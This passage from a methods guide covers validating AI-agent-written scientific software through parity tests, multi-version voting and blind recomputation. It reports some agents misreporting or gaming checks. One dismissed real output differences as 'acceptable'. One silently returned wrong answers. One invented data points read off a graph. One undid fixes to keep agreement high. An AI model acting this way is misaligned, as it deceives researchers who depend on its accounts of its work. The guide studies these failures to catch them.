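Comparing only the headline numbers can miss serious faults. Suppose a gene's treated-minus-untreated difference is 0.9 at one hospital site and 1.1 at a second, and untreated cells measure 1.0 higher at the second site. Each sample has 500 cells, with a standard deviation of 1 between cells. The reference implementation gives an effect of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.10. The new script might give any of the following results.

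| New script | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Batch adjustment dropped | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Treated and untreated labels swapped | −1.0 | 0.10 |
| Cells counted as replicates | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Natural logarithms | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Two of the four faults change only the standard error, not the effect. The fifth fault in the running example, which substitutes random numbers for a missing sample, would change nearly every value in the table.

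### The field report of July 2026

The field report by Li and colleagues, which OpenAI published in July 2026, contains some of the most detailed accounts of parity testing with AI-written code. Eight groups, mostly in computational biology, described software projects they had completed with AI agents. In seven of the eight, people put most of their effort into checking the results.

Readers can learn from the report what can go wrong and how some teams noticed, but not how often agents succeed. Only completed projects qualified, so groups that gave up are absent. The projects followed no common protocol, and each group wrote its own account. Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency and looked at some of the public files, but they did not reproduce every result. OpenAI sells one of the agents, and its staff worked on three of the eight projects.

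### How rustar-aligner reached 99.8% agreement

In one of the projects, developers from two open-source communities, scverse and nf-core, used Claude Code to rewrite STAR in the language Rust. STAR is a program that finds where in a genome each RNA read came from. It has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and many laboratories depend on it, although its active development seems to have stopped. The replacement is called rustar-aligner.

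They ran both programs on 10,000 reads of yeast RNA, with the same settings and the same index (a searchable copy of the genome). They then compared five fields for each read:

- its position;
- the code that describes gaps and insertions in its match to the genome;
- the mapping quality;
- the number of places where it fits;
- a flag for whether the two reads of a pair lie plausibly close together.

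The programs agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads, and neither program placed a read that the other left unplaced.

These percentages leave out ties. Some stretches of DNA occur several times in the genome, so a read can fit equally well in several places, and each program has to report one of them as the main position. scverse's *STAR compatibility* gives 96.5% as the raw agreement on position for single reads. The developers confirmed that 299 of the 313 disagreements were ties, in which both programs had found the same set of places. Without the ties, the programs agreed on 8,611 of 8,627 reads.

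Leaving out confirmed ties is reasonable, but the rule for paired reads was looser. It excluded 475 differences in which both programs reported the same mapping quality and the same number of places. Two positions can meet that rule without fitting the read equally well, so a few real errors could be among the 475. Also comparing the alignment scores would help rule this out.

The published counts also need care. For paired reads, scverse reports 16,284 matches out of 16,306. That is 99.865%, the figure it lists for an earlier version of the program. The difference from the current version's percentage is trivial, but a script that recalculates the figures for each release would prevent such mismatches. The project's front page, scverse's *rustar-aligner*, also describes the matches as "byte-for-byte identical", although the comparison covered only five fields.

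The agents had stalled at about 90% agreement with STAR. Several faults overlapped, so correcting one lowered the overall agreement, and the agent then undid the correction. The developers got past this by letting the agent add diagnostic output to both STAR and the new program. They could then follow a single read through both and find the first step where the programs diverged. They also had to accept temporary drops in agreement while the agent worked through the faults one at a time.

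One fault was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than". This matters only when two values are equal, so most reads looked right. The agent had also based some decisions on parts of STAR's code that are inactive for short reads. Editing those parts changed nothing, so the agent had to look elsewhere.

The blood-cell laboratory can trace a disagreement more easily, because its specification has five steps. Both scripts can save a table after each step, and the tester compares the tables in order. If the summed counts agree but the counts per million don't, the fault is in step 3. The final effects aren't worth studying until the tables for that step agree.

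### What the agreement rate missed

The developers next put rustar-aligner into nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used pipeline for RNA data that has its own tests. The pipeline revealed at least three more faults:

- Every base in a read has a quality score, which indicates how certain the sequencing machine was. The new program's scores were 33 too high, which doubled the reported average.
- The summary counted unmapped reads under the wrong headings.
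- In the alignments to RNA transcripts, fields describing the other read of a pair were missing. Salmon, a program that estimates gene activity from these alignments, therefore gave worse estimates.

The first fault probably came from a difference between file formats. Text files of reads store a quality score of q as the character numbered q + 33, while the binary files that aligners write store q itself. A program that reads the text format without subtracting 33 produces wrong scores that still look like ordinary numbers.

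The agreement rate could not have revealed any of this. Quality scores were not among the five fields, so all 10,000 reads could have had wrong scores while agreement stayed at 99.8%. Counts of unmapped reads are in a summary file and do not belong to any one read. The missing fields were in a different output from the one compared. Running Salmon revealed that they were missing because it needs them.

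Even for the fields it covers, a percentage doesn't show where the disagreements are. In a study with 20 million reads, a disagreement of 0.185% is 37,000 reads. These would hardly matter if they were scattered over the whole genome, but if they all came from one gene with 40,000 reads, that gene would almost vanish from the results. The tester should therefore count disagreements separately for each gene and each kind of read. The choice of yeast also matters, because a large part of what STAR does is handle the gaps left by introns (the stretches that cells cut out of RNA). Yeast has only a few hundred introns, while the human genome has well over a hundred thousand.

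For the blood cells, the equivalent of Salmon might be a program that uses the table of effects to find affected pathways. If that program requires missing values for cell types with too few cells and the new script writes zeros instead, the pathway results will change even though every reported effect matches the reference.

### When identical bytes are a fair demand

The strictest form of parity requires the output file to match the reference byte for byte. This is easy to check and leaves no room for an agent to accept a small difference as close enough. The requirement is reasonable when the input and settings fully determine the output, as they do for summed counts or copied identifiers. For example, the index that rustar-aligner builds for the yeast genome is identical to STAR's.

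Requiring identical output also suits small edits to an existing program. In another project from the field report, an agent cut the running time of HI.SIM, which simulates DNA reads, by 31% on four test workloads without changing a byte of output. The simulator depends on random numbers, but the same seed could still produce the same draws because the agent edited only parts of the original program. The agent worked with almost no human help and wrote its own tests, which would be much riskier with a vaguer criterion.

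Rounding can make a correct new program fail a byte-for-byte comparison, and allowing a tolerance doesn't always help. Most computers get 0.6000000000000001 when they add 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 from left to right, but 0.6 when they add the last two numbers first. If the next step keeps only genes with values above 0.6, one program keeps the gene and the other drops it, so a tolerance can't be applied. When a gene appears in only one of the outputs, the tester should check whether its unrounded value is very close to a threshold before looking for a bug.

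Ties cause similar trouble in any program that sorts or ranks. The specification can include a rule for breaking them, such as ordering genes with equal effects alphabetically. Otherwise, the tester can compare the sets of tied items and ignore their order.

Giving both programs the same seed usually doesn't make their results match if they have different random-number generators. STAR and rustar-aligner both use a seed to break ties, but they generate different sequences of random numbers from it. For a permutation test, the tester can save the 1,000 shuffles in a file and have both programs read them. The results should then agree to within rounding.

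Where that is impractical, the tester can compare the difference between programs with the difference between runs of one program that use different seeds. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* does this for Louvain clustering, which sorts cells into groups. It measures agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index was 0.96 between runs that differed only in their seed and 0.85 between Seurat and Scanpy on the same input, so chance alone did not explain the difference between the packages.

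Files can also differ in ways that don't matter, such as a date in the header. The tester can remove these differences before comparing, but each removal can hide an error. For example, sorting the rows of both tables hides a wrong row order, which would matter if the next program matched rows by position.

### Test data that are too small

RustQC is a single program that replaces 15 programs for checking the quality of RNA data. In *Introducing RustQC*, Ewels (2026) reports that he had a working trial version after one weekend, followed by weeks of validation. He had never written Rust and did not review the code line by line. Instead, he ran nf-core/rnaseq once with the original programs and once with RustQC, and compared the outputs. He then used stored copies of the expected files to detect any later change in a value, column or file name.

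Small test files were not enough, because many edge cases appeared only in datasets of realistic size. If a fault affects one read in 100,000, a test with 10,000 reads has about a 10% chance of including an affected read, whereas a dataset of 186 million reads, the size of Ewels's main benchmark, would include about 1,860. If two implementations agree on all n independent reads tested, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a test with 10,000 reads, that limit is 0.03%, which would be about 56,000 reads in the larger dataset.

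The agent nearly always identified the remaining differences, but it tended to call them "acceptable" and move on. It also tended to return a wrong answer silently when asked for something the program did not support, until Ewels insisted on an error message. The agent therefore could not be left to decide whether the outputs matched.

Ewels's claim in the April announcement that users could switch to RustQC "with zero risk to scientific conclusions" was too strong. The gene counts were byte-identical, but other outputs were only near-identical, and the benchmarks had concentrated on human data. The later field report mentions tests on several organisms, but parity is still established only for the kinds of data and settings that have been compared. RustQC also includes only the features that this one pipeline uses.

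### A tolerance for a neural network

MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system's T cells. Its developers wanted to move its neural networks from TensorFlow, an ageing software library, to another library, PyTorch. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns writing and reviewing the new code, changing nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

The developers made the new version load the old version's trained weights, the numbers a network learns from data. Newly trained networks would have differed by chance, so comparing them would have needed a loose tolerance. With the same weights, both versions should give almost the same prediction, so the acceptance criterion could be much stricter than the 0.25 posterior standard deviations allowed for bayesm-rs, whose results depend on random draws.

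The developers compared the outputs for 315 combinations of a protein fragment and a variant of the gene that determines how cells display it. Every predicted quantity, including the percentile ranks that the program calculates from its raw scores, had to agree within small absolute and relative tolerances. Many early disagreements arose because the two libraries have different defaults. For example, they treat the ends of a sequence differently unless the programmer specifies how.

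The test found such faults, but 315 combinations are few for a program that covers thousands of gene variants. For a similar migration, it would be sensible to test the shortest and longest permitted fragments and some rare variants, since a random sample may contain none of them.

### Rewriting methods from their papers

*From Articles to Code* (Movassaghi, Momenzadeh and Meyer, 2025) tested whether language models could rebuild published methods from the papers alone. The researchers gave models such as o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro the original article and told them to forget anything else they knew about the method. A prompt cannot make a model forget its training data, so some of the code may have come from memory. The models are also well behind current ones, but what the code is compared with still matters.

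The easiest case was the random forest, a method that predicts a category by combining many decision trees. Two AI models wrote versions that were about as accurate as the standard package on 100 random splits of a small flower dataset. Similar accuracy does not show that the versions are equivalent to the package, because two programs can be right equally often and still disagree about individual flowers.

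The second method was ComBat, a widely used batch correction. Three of the five models wrote code that ran on the first attempt. Movassaghi and colleagues generated 100 artificial datasets with two batches and two classes. They corrected the datasets with each version and with an established Python package, then scored the results with silhouette width, LISI and classifier accuracy. All the versions scored about the same.

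This shows that each version removed the batch effects from simple data, but not that each one implements ComBat. The method estimates a shift for each gene in each batch, then pulls the estimates towards the average over all genes. Suppose a gene's raw shift is 1.0 and ComBat reduces it to 0.8. A version that skipped the second step would subtract 1.0, so its corrected values would be off by 0.2, yet the batches would still mix well and the scores would hardly change. ComBat uses no random numbers, so a tester can compare every corrected value with the package's.

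The third case shows the value of comparing output fields separately. The program Augusta infers which genes regulate which others and whether each connection raises (plus) or lowers (minus) the target gene's activity. The version by o4-mini-high found exactly the same connections as the original, but its signs were no better than guesses, with scores of about 0.5 and 0.46 out of 1. The article didn't specify several choices, such as whether to divide each gene's activity into ranges of equal width or with equal numbers of measurements. Once the model received the original source code, it identified the differences and reproduced the output exactly.

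Different random draws probably caused a smaller discrepancy in gene set enrichment analysis, which tests whether a pathway's genes tend to rank high or low in a list. The model's version and the standard package both used seed 42 and 1,000 permutations. They selected the same 15 top pathways, but with slightly different significance values. Two correct programs would be expected to show this if their random draws differed, but a small fault could look the same.

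### References that legitimately differ

Two established programs can disagree because their designers made different choices. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* compares Seurat 5.0.2 with Scanpy 1.9.5 on about 10,000 human blood cells. Both packages begin by selecting the genes that vary most between cells. With default settings, only 22% of the genes selected by at least one package were selected by both. Using the same selection method in both packages removed the difference.

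With default settings, Seurat and Scanpy had a 62% overlap in marker genes, which distinguish one group of cells from the rest. The overlap rose to 73% when Scanpy used Seurat's filters and statistical corrections, and to 99% when both packages also started from the same groups of cells. When Seurat was set to match Scanpy instead, the overlap fell to 38%, because Seurat has no option to switch off its correction for ties. A tester should therefore check which program can be set to match the other before comparing them.

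The last 1% came from the effects themselves. The two packages' effects had a concordance of 0.98, on a measure that penalises shifts and changes of scale as well as scatter. Yet for 4,109 of the 135,185 effects, Scanpy reported a value near 30 or −30 where Seurat reported one near zero. The likely cause is a gene that is absent from one of the groups. To avoid dividing by zero, Scanpy adds a billionth to each group's average, and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. Anyone who sorted genes by effect would see very different lists, even though neither package crashed or miscalculated. Plotting one package's effects against the other's immediately reveals this disagreement, which is not apparent from the concordance alone.

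### References that are wrong or missing

A script that matches the reference also reproduces its mistakes. Seurat and Scanpy's default tests for marker genes treat each cell as a separate observation. If the blood-cell laboratory used one of those tests as the reference for its treatment effect, a script that wrongly counted cells as replicates could match it perfectly, and a correct script would fail the comparison.

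Sometimes the new program's output is better. For four paired-read alignments, rustar-aligner found a higher-scoring position than STAR, and the developers kept these results and listed the cases publicly. In one case, the read matched the genome perfectly at the new position but had six mismatches at STAR's. Anyone can confirm this by counting the mismatches, without trusting either program. It is good to require such independent evidence for every intended difference, because otherwise an agent could call any failure an improvement.

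A published equation can serve as a reference too, with the same risk. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a simulation of tritium, a fuel for fusion reactors, in a ceramic. Radiation damages the ceramic, and the defects trap tritium. Heating repairs some of the defects, which frees the tritium inside them. The amount of trapped tritium, C, should therefore change at the rate

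capture − release − kC,

where k is the rate at which defects disappear. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 left out the last term, as its source paper had done. Its program overestimated the trapped tritium and responded wrongly to the repair of defects. The developers found the mistake through critical human review and extensive testing, after automated checks alone had failed to reveal it.

The term was easy to miss, perhaps partly because it is small. With the published parameters, k at 700 kelvin is about 300 times smaller than the rate of ordinary release. The developers later adjusted eight parameters to fit the measured tritium release, which reduced the error from 23.1% to 9.2%. If the term had still been missing, wrong values for the other parameters might have compensated for it, and the curve could have looked just as convincing.

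In a second simulation, the errors were in the reference data. The developers asked an agent to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, so the developers had to read the graph by hand. A simple safeguard is to plot the extracted values over the original figure before comparing anything with them.

It can also be unclear which program is the reference. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code reproduce and improve eleven published algorithms. Some of the original authors' code differed from their paper's description. In one case, the public code found a different number of patterns than the article reported, so it may not have been the version that produced the published results.

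For another algorithm, the original simulator was proprietary. The agent wrote a simplified substitute, tested it on 50 computer networks instead of the paper's 200, and compared the results with the published figures. The substitute is not an independent reference because the same agent wrote it. Suwannik acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous.

Even when no established program does the whole analysis, some may do parts of it. For example, if the blood-cell laboratory had no older script, it could check the summed counts against a standard package and calculate the logarithms and site averages for a few genes in a spreadsheet.

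## Comparing several newly written implementations

A laboratory with no trusted program to compare against can have models write one or more additional scripts from the same specification. If two scripts give different results on the same input, at least one is wrong or the specification allows more than one answer. If they agree, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way.

Software engineers call this approach N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, every program runs on every input, and the majority answer is used. The idea dates from the 1970s and is borrowed from hardware, where a spare component takes over when another breaks. It works well only if the programs fail independently. Voting can't correct a common-mode failure, in which separately written programs fail on the same input.

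### How a shared fault changes the arithmetic

Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer on 5% of inputs. If they fail independently, at least two of them are wrong together on

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

of inputs, or 0.7%. The vote has removed most of the failures.

Suppose all three programs contain the same fault, which makes them wrong on 3% of inputs. For each program to have a total error rate of 5%, it must also fail independently on 2.06% of the remaining inputs. Two or more of these independent failures coincide on 0.13% of those remaining inputs. The majority is therefore wrong on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0013 = 3.1% of all inputs.

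| | Independent failures | Shared fault on 3% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three wrong | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Majority of five wrong | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Both of two programs wrong | 0.25% | 3.0% |

The last row matters most to a laboratory. Aircraft computers have to vote because the aircraft needs an answer immediately, but a researcher can stop and investigate every disagreement. A wrong result then gets through only if all the programs are wrong in the same way. Two programs already give most of that protection, and a third mainly helps identify which of the first two is likely to be wrong. Adding more programs does not bring the figure below 3%.

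Programs can fail together even without a common fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose every program handles 90% of inputs correctly and has a 50% chance of failing on each of the rest, independently of the other programs. Each program is then wrong on 5% of all inputs. A majority vote of three programs also has a 50% chance of being wrong on each hard input, so it too is wrong on 5% of all inputs.

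### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with coding agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on one million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

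In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and million inputs. Five coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, ran a total of 23 models, and each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Only four of the other 21 gave wrong output, and the rest crashed or delivered no program.

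Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how alike the failures were, because about 85 of the expected 115 come from chance overlaps with one program that failed 10,469 times. The 17 Rust programs had 419 shared failures, compared with five expected under independence.

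The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the programs all failed on the same inputs. Those 16 included programs in all three languages and from more than one coding tool.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

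Much of that fall comes from outvoting the one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program failed on 173 inputs and the average trio, judging from the published figures, on between 112 and 140. Voting was less effective against the shared fault. A program picked at random had a one in three chance of being in the group of 16, and a random trio had a one in four chance of including at least two of them, which is enough for a wrong answer to win the vote.

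### The parts of the specification behind the shared faults

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the specification requires the smallest circle that contains them. These circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

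The specification is clear on this point. The models probably used the same formula because it is familiar, as a class of students might. The fault affected about 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests had an 8% chance of including an affected input. A single test with a flat triangle, chosen by someone who had thought about the geometry, would have exposed the fault in all the programs.

Another shared failure did come from an ambiguity. Two conditions concern the angle between three points, and the specification is unclear about whether a program should measure the angle itself or the larger angle on the other side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the specification also requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, and its margin depends on the size of the numbers, so the two angles gave different results in borderline cases. Some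 programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger angle and were counted as wrong, although their reading is defensible.

The experiment used only one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced a single program. Another run would give different counts. The original specification is also public, so the models may have learned from some of the same published solutions.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

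Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more tasks, 224 problems from programming contests. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. Every problem then had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 tests of edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

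To measure whether two programs fail together, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and their failures are unrelated, the expected overlap is

E = F₁F₂ / T.

For example, if one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, they would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. If they share three, the overlap is 2.4 standard deviations above that average.

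Across all pairs of programs, the average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of the difference arises because there were more edge-case tests, and the same degree of overlap gives a larger score with more tests. The calculation also assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the excess comes from hard tests that many programs fail for different reasons. When most programs fail a test, a majority vote is wrong whether or not they fail for the same reason.

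Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much voting helped. They counted a problem as solved only if the majority passed every test. Single programs solved 88% of problems, trios 90% and groups of five 91%. They divided this gain by the gain that independent failures would have given:

| Versions combined | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
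| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain, and only about a quarter when one model wrote all the versions. Telling a model to be unconventional made almost no difference.

Programs that fail on different tests can still share a mistake, which the test results alone may not reveal. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem, about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most failed because they relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of checking how the values were arranged.

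Contest problems are short and precisely worded. Nogueira and colleagues argue that implementations are therefore more likely to fail independently on them than on a research specification, which leaves more room for shared misreadings. But the models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, and the shared faults found in it, such as algorithms that run out of time on large inputs, may be less common in newer models.

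### Why voting looks better in one study than in the other

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that it falls well short. Their results differ less than their conclusions, since in both studies programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, and voting still did better than the average program.

If the programs in the missile experiment had failed independently, the average trio would have had about 0.3 failures per million inputs. Voting lowered the average from 387 to 131, which is 66% of the possible reduction. Without the one very bad program, voting achieved between 19% and 35% of the possible reduction. The comparison with the contest problems is rough, because one study counts failed inputs and the other counts problems with no failure at all, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference comes from a single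 program.

Voting did not beat the best single program in either study. On the contest problems, the strongest pair of models solved 97%, while GPT-OSS, one of the two, solved 98% alone. In the missile experiment, 27 individual programs had no failures. But a laboratory doesn't know in advance which of its programs is the good one, so having several mainly protects it against relying on a bad one.

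### Keeping the versions separate

For the blood-cell study, the laboratory could have a Claude model write one script and a GPT model another. Using different model families makes more difference than using different programming languages or prompts. Changing the language may help more in research than in contests, though, because R and Python scripts usually rely on different packages. Two scripts that call the same package with the same unsuitable default will give matching results, even if different models wrote them.

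It is less clear which models' failures differ most. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. The two studies measure different things. A strong model may avoid the simple mistakes that weaker models share, and its few remaining errors may be on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. A laboratory can't assume that two leading models will make different mistakes, so it should test them on synthetic data with a known answer.

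Each model should receive only the specification and the input files. If it sees the first script, it may copy the script's structure and faults. It also must not have access to the expected results, as when testing with synthetic data.

In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (Hashimoto and Tomai, 2026), a second model family found an error that the first had missed. The system analysed published measurements of materials that turn heat into electricity. These materials are usually scored by zT, a unitless number equal to another quantity, Z, multiplied by the temperature. In six of 12 analyses, the agents had stored values of Z as if they were zT. One sample at 231 kelvin had a stored zT of 0.00266 instead of 0.614.

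A Claude model checked one of the system's answers against the stored records and accepted the averages because they matched. GPT-6 Astra then checked the same answer without seeing the first check and found that the records themselves were wrong. Hashimoto and Tomai had Claude count the affected rows, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program for the same count. That program found nine rows that Claude's matching had missed because the agents had averaged those rows' values with others. In total, the fault affected 18,424 rows.

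The fault was hard to detect from the prediction models' accuracy scores. After Hashimoto and Tomai removed the affected rows and retrained the models, the main score (R², which is 1 for perfect predictions) changed by at most 0.025. One scientific comparison changed much more. The zT of nanostructured iron silicide had appeared 69% higher than that of the bulk material, but the difference fell to 36%.

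This is a single case, and another Claude model might also have found the fault on a second attempt. Claude wrote the prompts for GPT-6 Astra and selected the supporting material, so the two checks were not fully separate. Hashimoto and Tomai warn that using another model family doesn't make the framing of the task independent.

### Comparing more than the final answer

Both missile experiments compared 241 output values for each input, although the program's purpose is to make one decision, whether to launch. A launch requires every condition in a set to hold. If one condition already forbids it, a mistake in another doesn't change the decision, so two programs can reach the same decision even when they evaluate the conditions differently.

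The blood-cell scripts can also agree even when one is wrong, since a script that ignores the sites gives the same effect as a correct one. The laboratory should therefore compare every output field and the tables saved after each of the five steps, as it would with a reference implementation. The specification has to define the format of these tables, or the scripts will differ in ways that don't matter.

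The tester should also run the scripts on more than the study's own data. A generator can produce thousands of small datasets with unusual features, such as a cell type missing from one sample, and a program can report every dataset on which the scripts' results differ. The tester needs to work out the right answer only for those datasets, which are often small enough to calculate by hand.

### Settling a disagreement

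When scripts disagree, the majority's answer can be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily win the vote.

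The same can happen in the blood-cell study. Three scripts might all report an effect of 1.0 for a gene, but two give a standard error of 0.04 and the third gives 0.10. The two that agree may both have counted cells as replicates, as much published code does. Working through the specification's formula shows which standard error is correct, and it may be the third script's 0.10.

To resolve a disagreement, the tester finds the first saved table in which the scripts differ and cuts the input down to the smallest example that still shows the difference, perhaps one gene in 20 cells. The tester then works out that step by hand from the specification. If the specification gives a clear answer, at least one script has a fault. If it doesn't, the tester adds the missing rule and has all the scripts rewritten or corrected. Without a precise specification, much of the disagreement will come from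 ordinary variation between runs, not from faults.

If an agent revises its code to match another script's result, the agreement between the two scripts is no longer evidence that either is correct. The laboratory should therefore save the first results from every script before anyone compares them. When an agent needs to correct its code, the laboratory should tell it which rule the code broke without giving it the expected number.

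Agreement after an honest repair also deserves some caution. If two scripts disagreed about ten genes and the tester resolved all ten, the scripts now match on those genes by construction. Running both on new synthetic data shows whether they also match elsewhere.

### When the outputs are continuous estimates

To take a majority vote on decimal results, the tester first has to use the tolerance chosen in advance to decide which results count as the same. With three or more programs, the tester can use the median instead of a vote. If the estimates are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.69, the median is 1.00, while the outlier lowers the mean to about 0.90.

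The pattern of differences across genes is more informative than the median. If one script's effects are always 0.69 times the other's, it probably used natural logarithms instead of base 2. If the effects are equal but opposite in sign, one script has swapped the treatment labels. If they are unrelated, one script may have matched the metadata to the wrong cells.

Averaging the estimates removes little of an error that the programs share. If n estimates have equally variable errors with a correlation of r between each pair, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent errors, which is the same design effect as for cells. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions. At that value, averaging three estimates reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared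 with 42% if the errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by only 12%. The exact correlation will differ for analysis code, but a shared misreading of the specification would have the same effect.

The spread between the programs' results also cannot replace a standard error, because all the programs use the same four samples. If five scripts estimate the drug's effect at between 0.99 and 1.01, their agreement shows only that they calculate nearly the same thing.

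In some fields, even careful calculations of the same quantity differ noticeably. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) tested 14 machine-learning models that predict the energy of a crystal. Researchers usually test such models against a database of quantum-mechanical calculations, which they treat as correct. Hart and Pursley first compared three of these databases with one another. Across the structures the databases shared, the median difference was 6 to 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The mean was 16 to 30, even after excluding the most extreme cases, because a minority of structures differed by far more.

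A model that differs from one database by 20 units on average may therefore be as accurate as a second database. Comparing that average with the typical difference of 6 to 8 would make the model look much worse than it is. The same choice between mean and median arises when comparing two analysis scripts. The median shows whether the scripts usually agree, but it can hide a few serious disagreements that the mean reveals.

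Hart and Pursley also found thousands of structures on which most of the models agreed with each other but not with the reference database. They looked for the same crystals in other databases instead of assuming that the models were right. When those databases had a matching entry, it usually agreed with the models. The main comparison database had no matching entry for 7,067 structures, and the cause of those disagreements remains unsettled. The caution was justified because the models' errors were not independent. Errors were more similar between models trained on the same data (average rank correlation 0.61) than between models trained on different data (0.40).

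### Recomputing a manuscript's numbers blind

In the same study, the researchers did not read their analysis code line by line. Claude Code wrote it under their direction, and they decided on every analysis themselves. To check the results, they turned statements in the manuscript into written specifications for each number. Separate agents received these specifications and the raw data, but were not given the printed values or told to match them. The agents wrote new code and recomputed 801 numbers. Every mismatch was then traced through the original scripts and resolved.

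Hart and Pursley added two further checks. When they later changed the analysis, the new code had to reproduce the old output exactly before its results could replace the earlier ones. They also had a separate AI reviewer, instructed to act as a referee, compare the manuscript's claims with the data files. After the 801 numbers had been recomputed, they changed their method for matching crystals between databases and put the new results through the same kinds of check.

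Blind recomputation can catch mistakes that tests of a script miss. Even when the script is correct, a number in the manuscript may come from an outdated version of the data or have been copied from the wrong row. Recomputation also tests the text, because if an agent can't reproduce a number from its description, the description may be too vague for readers as well.

Recomputing a described number gives much less protection against a wrong method. If the blood-cell manuscript described a standard error that treats cells as replicates, a separate agent would compute the same number. A fault in the raw data would also go undetected, since both calculations use the same data. All the models that Hart and Pursley name are versions of Claude. The contest problems suggest that this makes the calculations considerably less independent, although recomputing a described number leaves less room for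 shared mistakes than writing a whole program does.

For the blood-cell study, the laboratory could blank out every result in its draft, then give a model from another company the draft, the specification, the raw counts and the metadata, and have it fill in the blanks. The laboratory should record how many of the model's answers differ from the original results before anyone investigates them. Hart and Pursley do not report that figure. Three mismatches among 801 numbers would suggest that the original code was mostly sound, while 80 would suggest that more faults remain in the parts nobody recomputed, even if all 80 had been resolved.

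## Scoring separation and mixing with silhouette width and LISI

Blind recomputation works for numbers that have one right value, but two correct scripts can place the same cells at different coordinates in the blood-cell study's embedding. Because there is no ground truth for where each cell should lie, researchers judge embeddings with reference metrics, which are summary scores they compute on real output and treat as signs of quality.

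After batch correction, cells of different types should stay apart, and cells of the same type from different batches should mix. Silhouette width and LISI can each measure separation, using cell types as labels, or mixing, using batches as labels. An embedding can get an excellent mixing score and still be badly wrong.

### Silhouette width

For one cell, let a be its mean distance to the other cells in its own group, and b its mean distance to the cells in the nearest other group. The cell's silhouette width is

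s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A cell with a = 2 and b = 8 has a silhouette width of 0.75. A value near 1 means the cell is much closer to its own group than to any other. At 0, it is equally close to its own group and another, and below 0, it is closer to the other group. The average silhouette width (ASW) is the mean over all cells.

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, use two versions. In the first, the groups are cell types, and the score is

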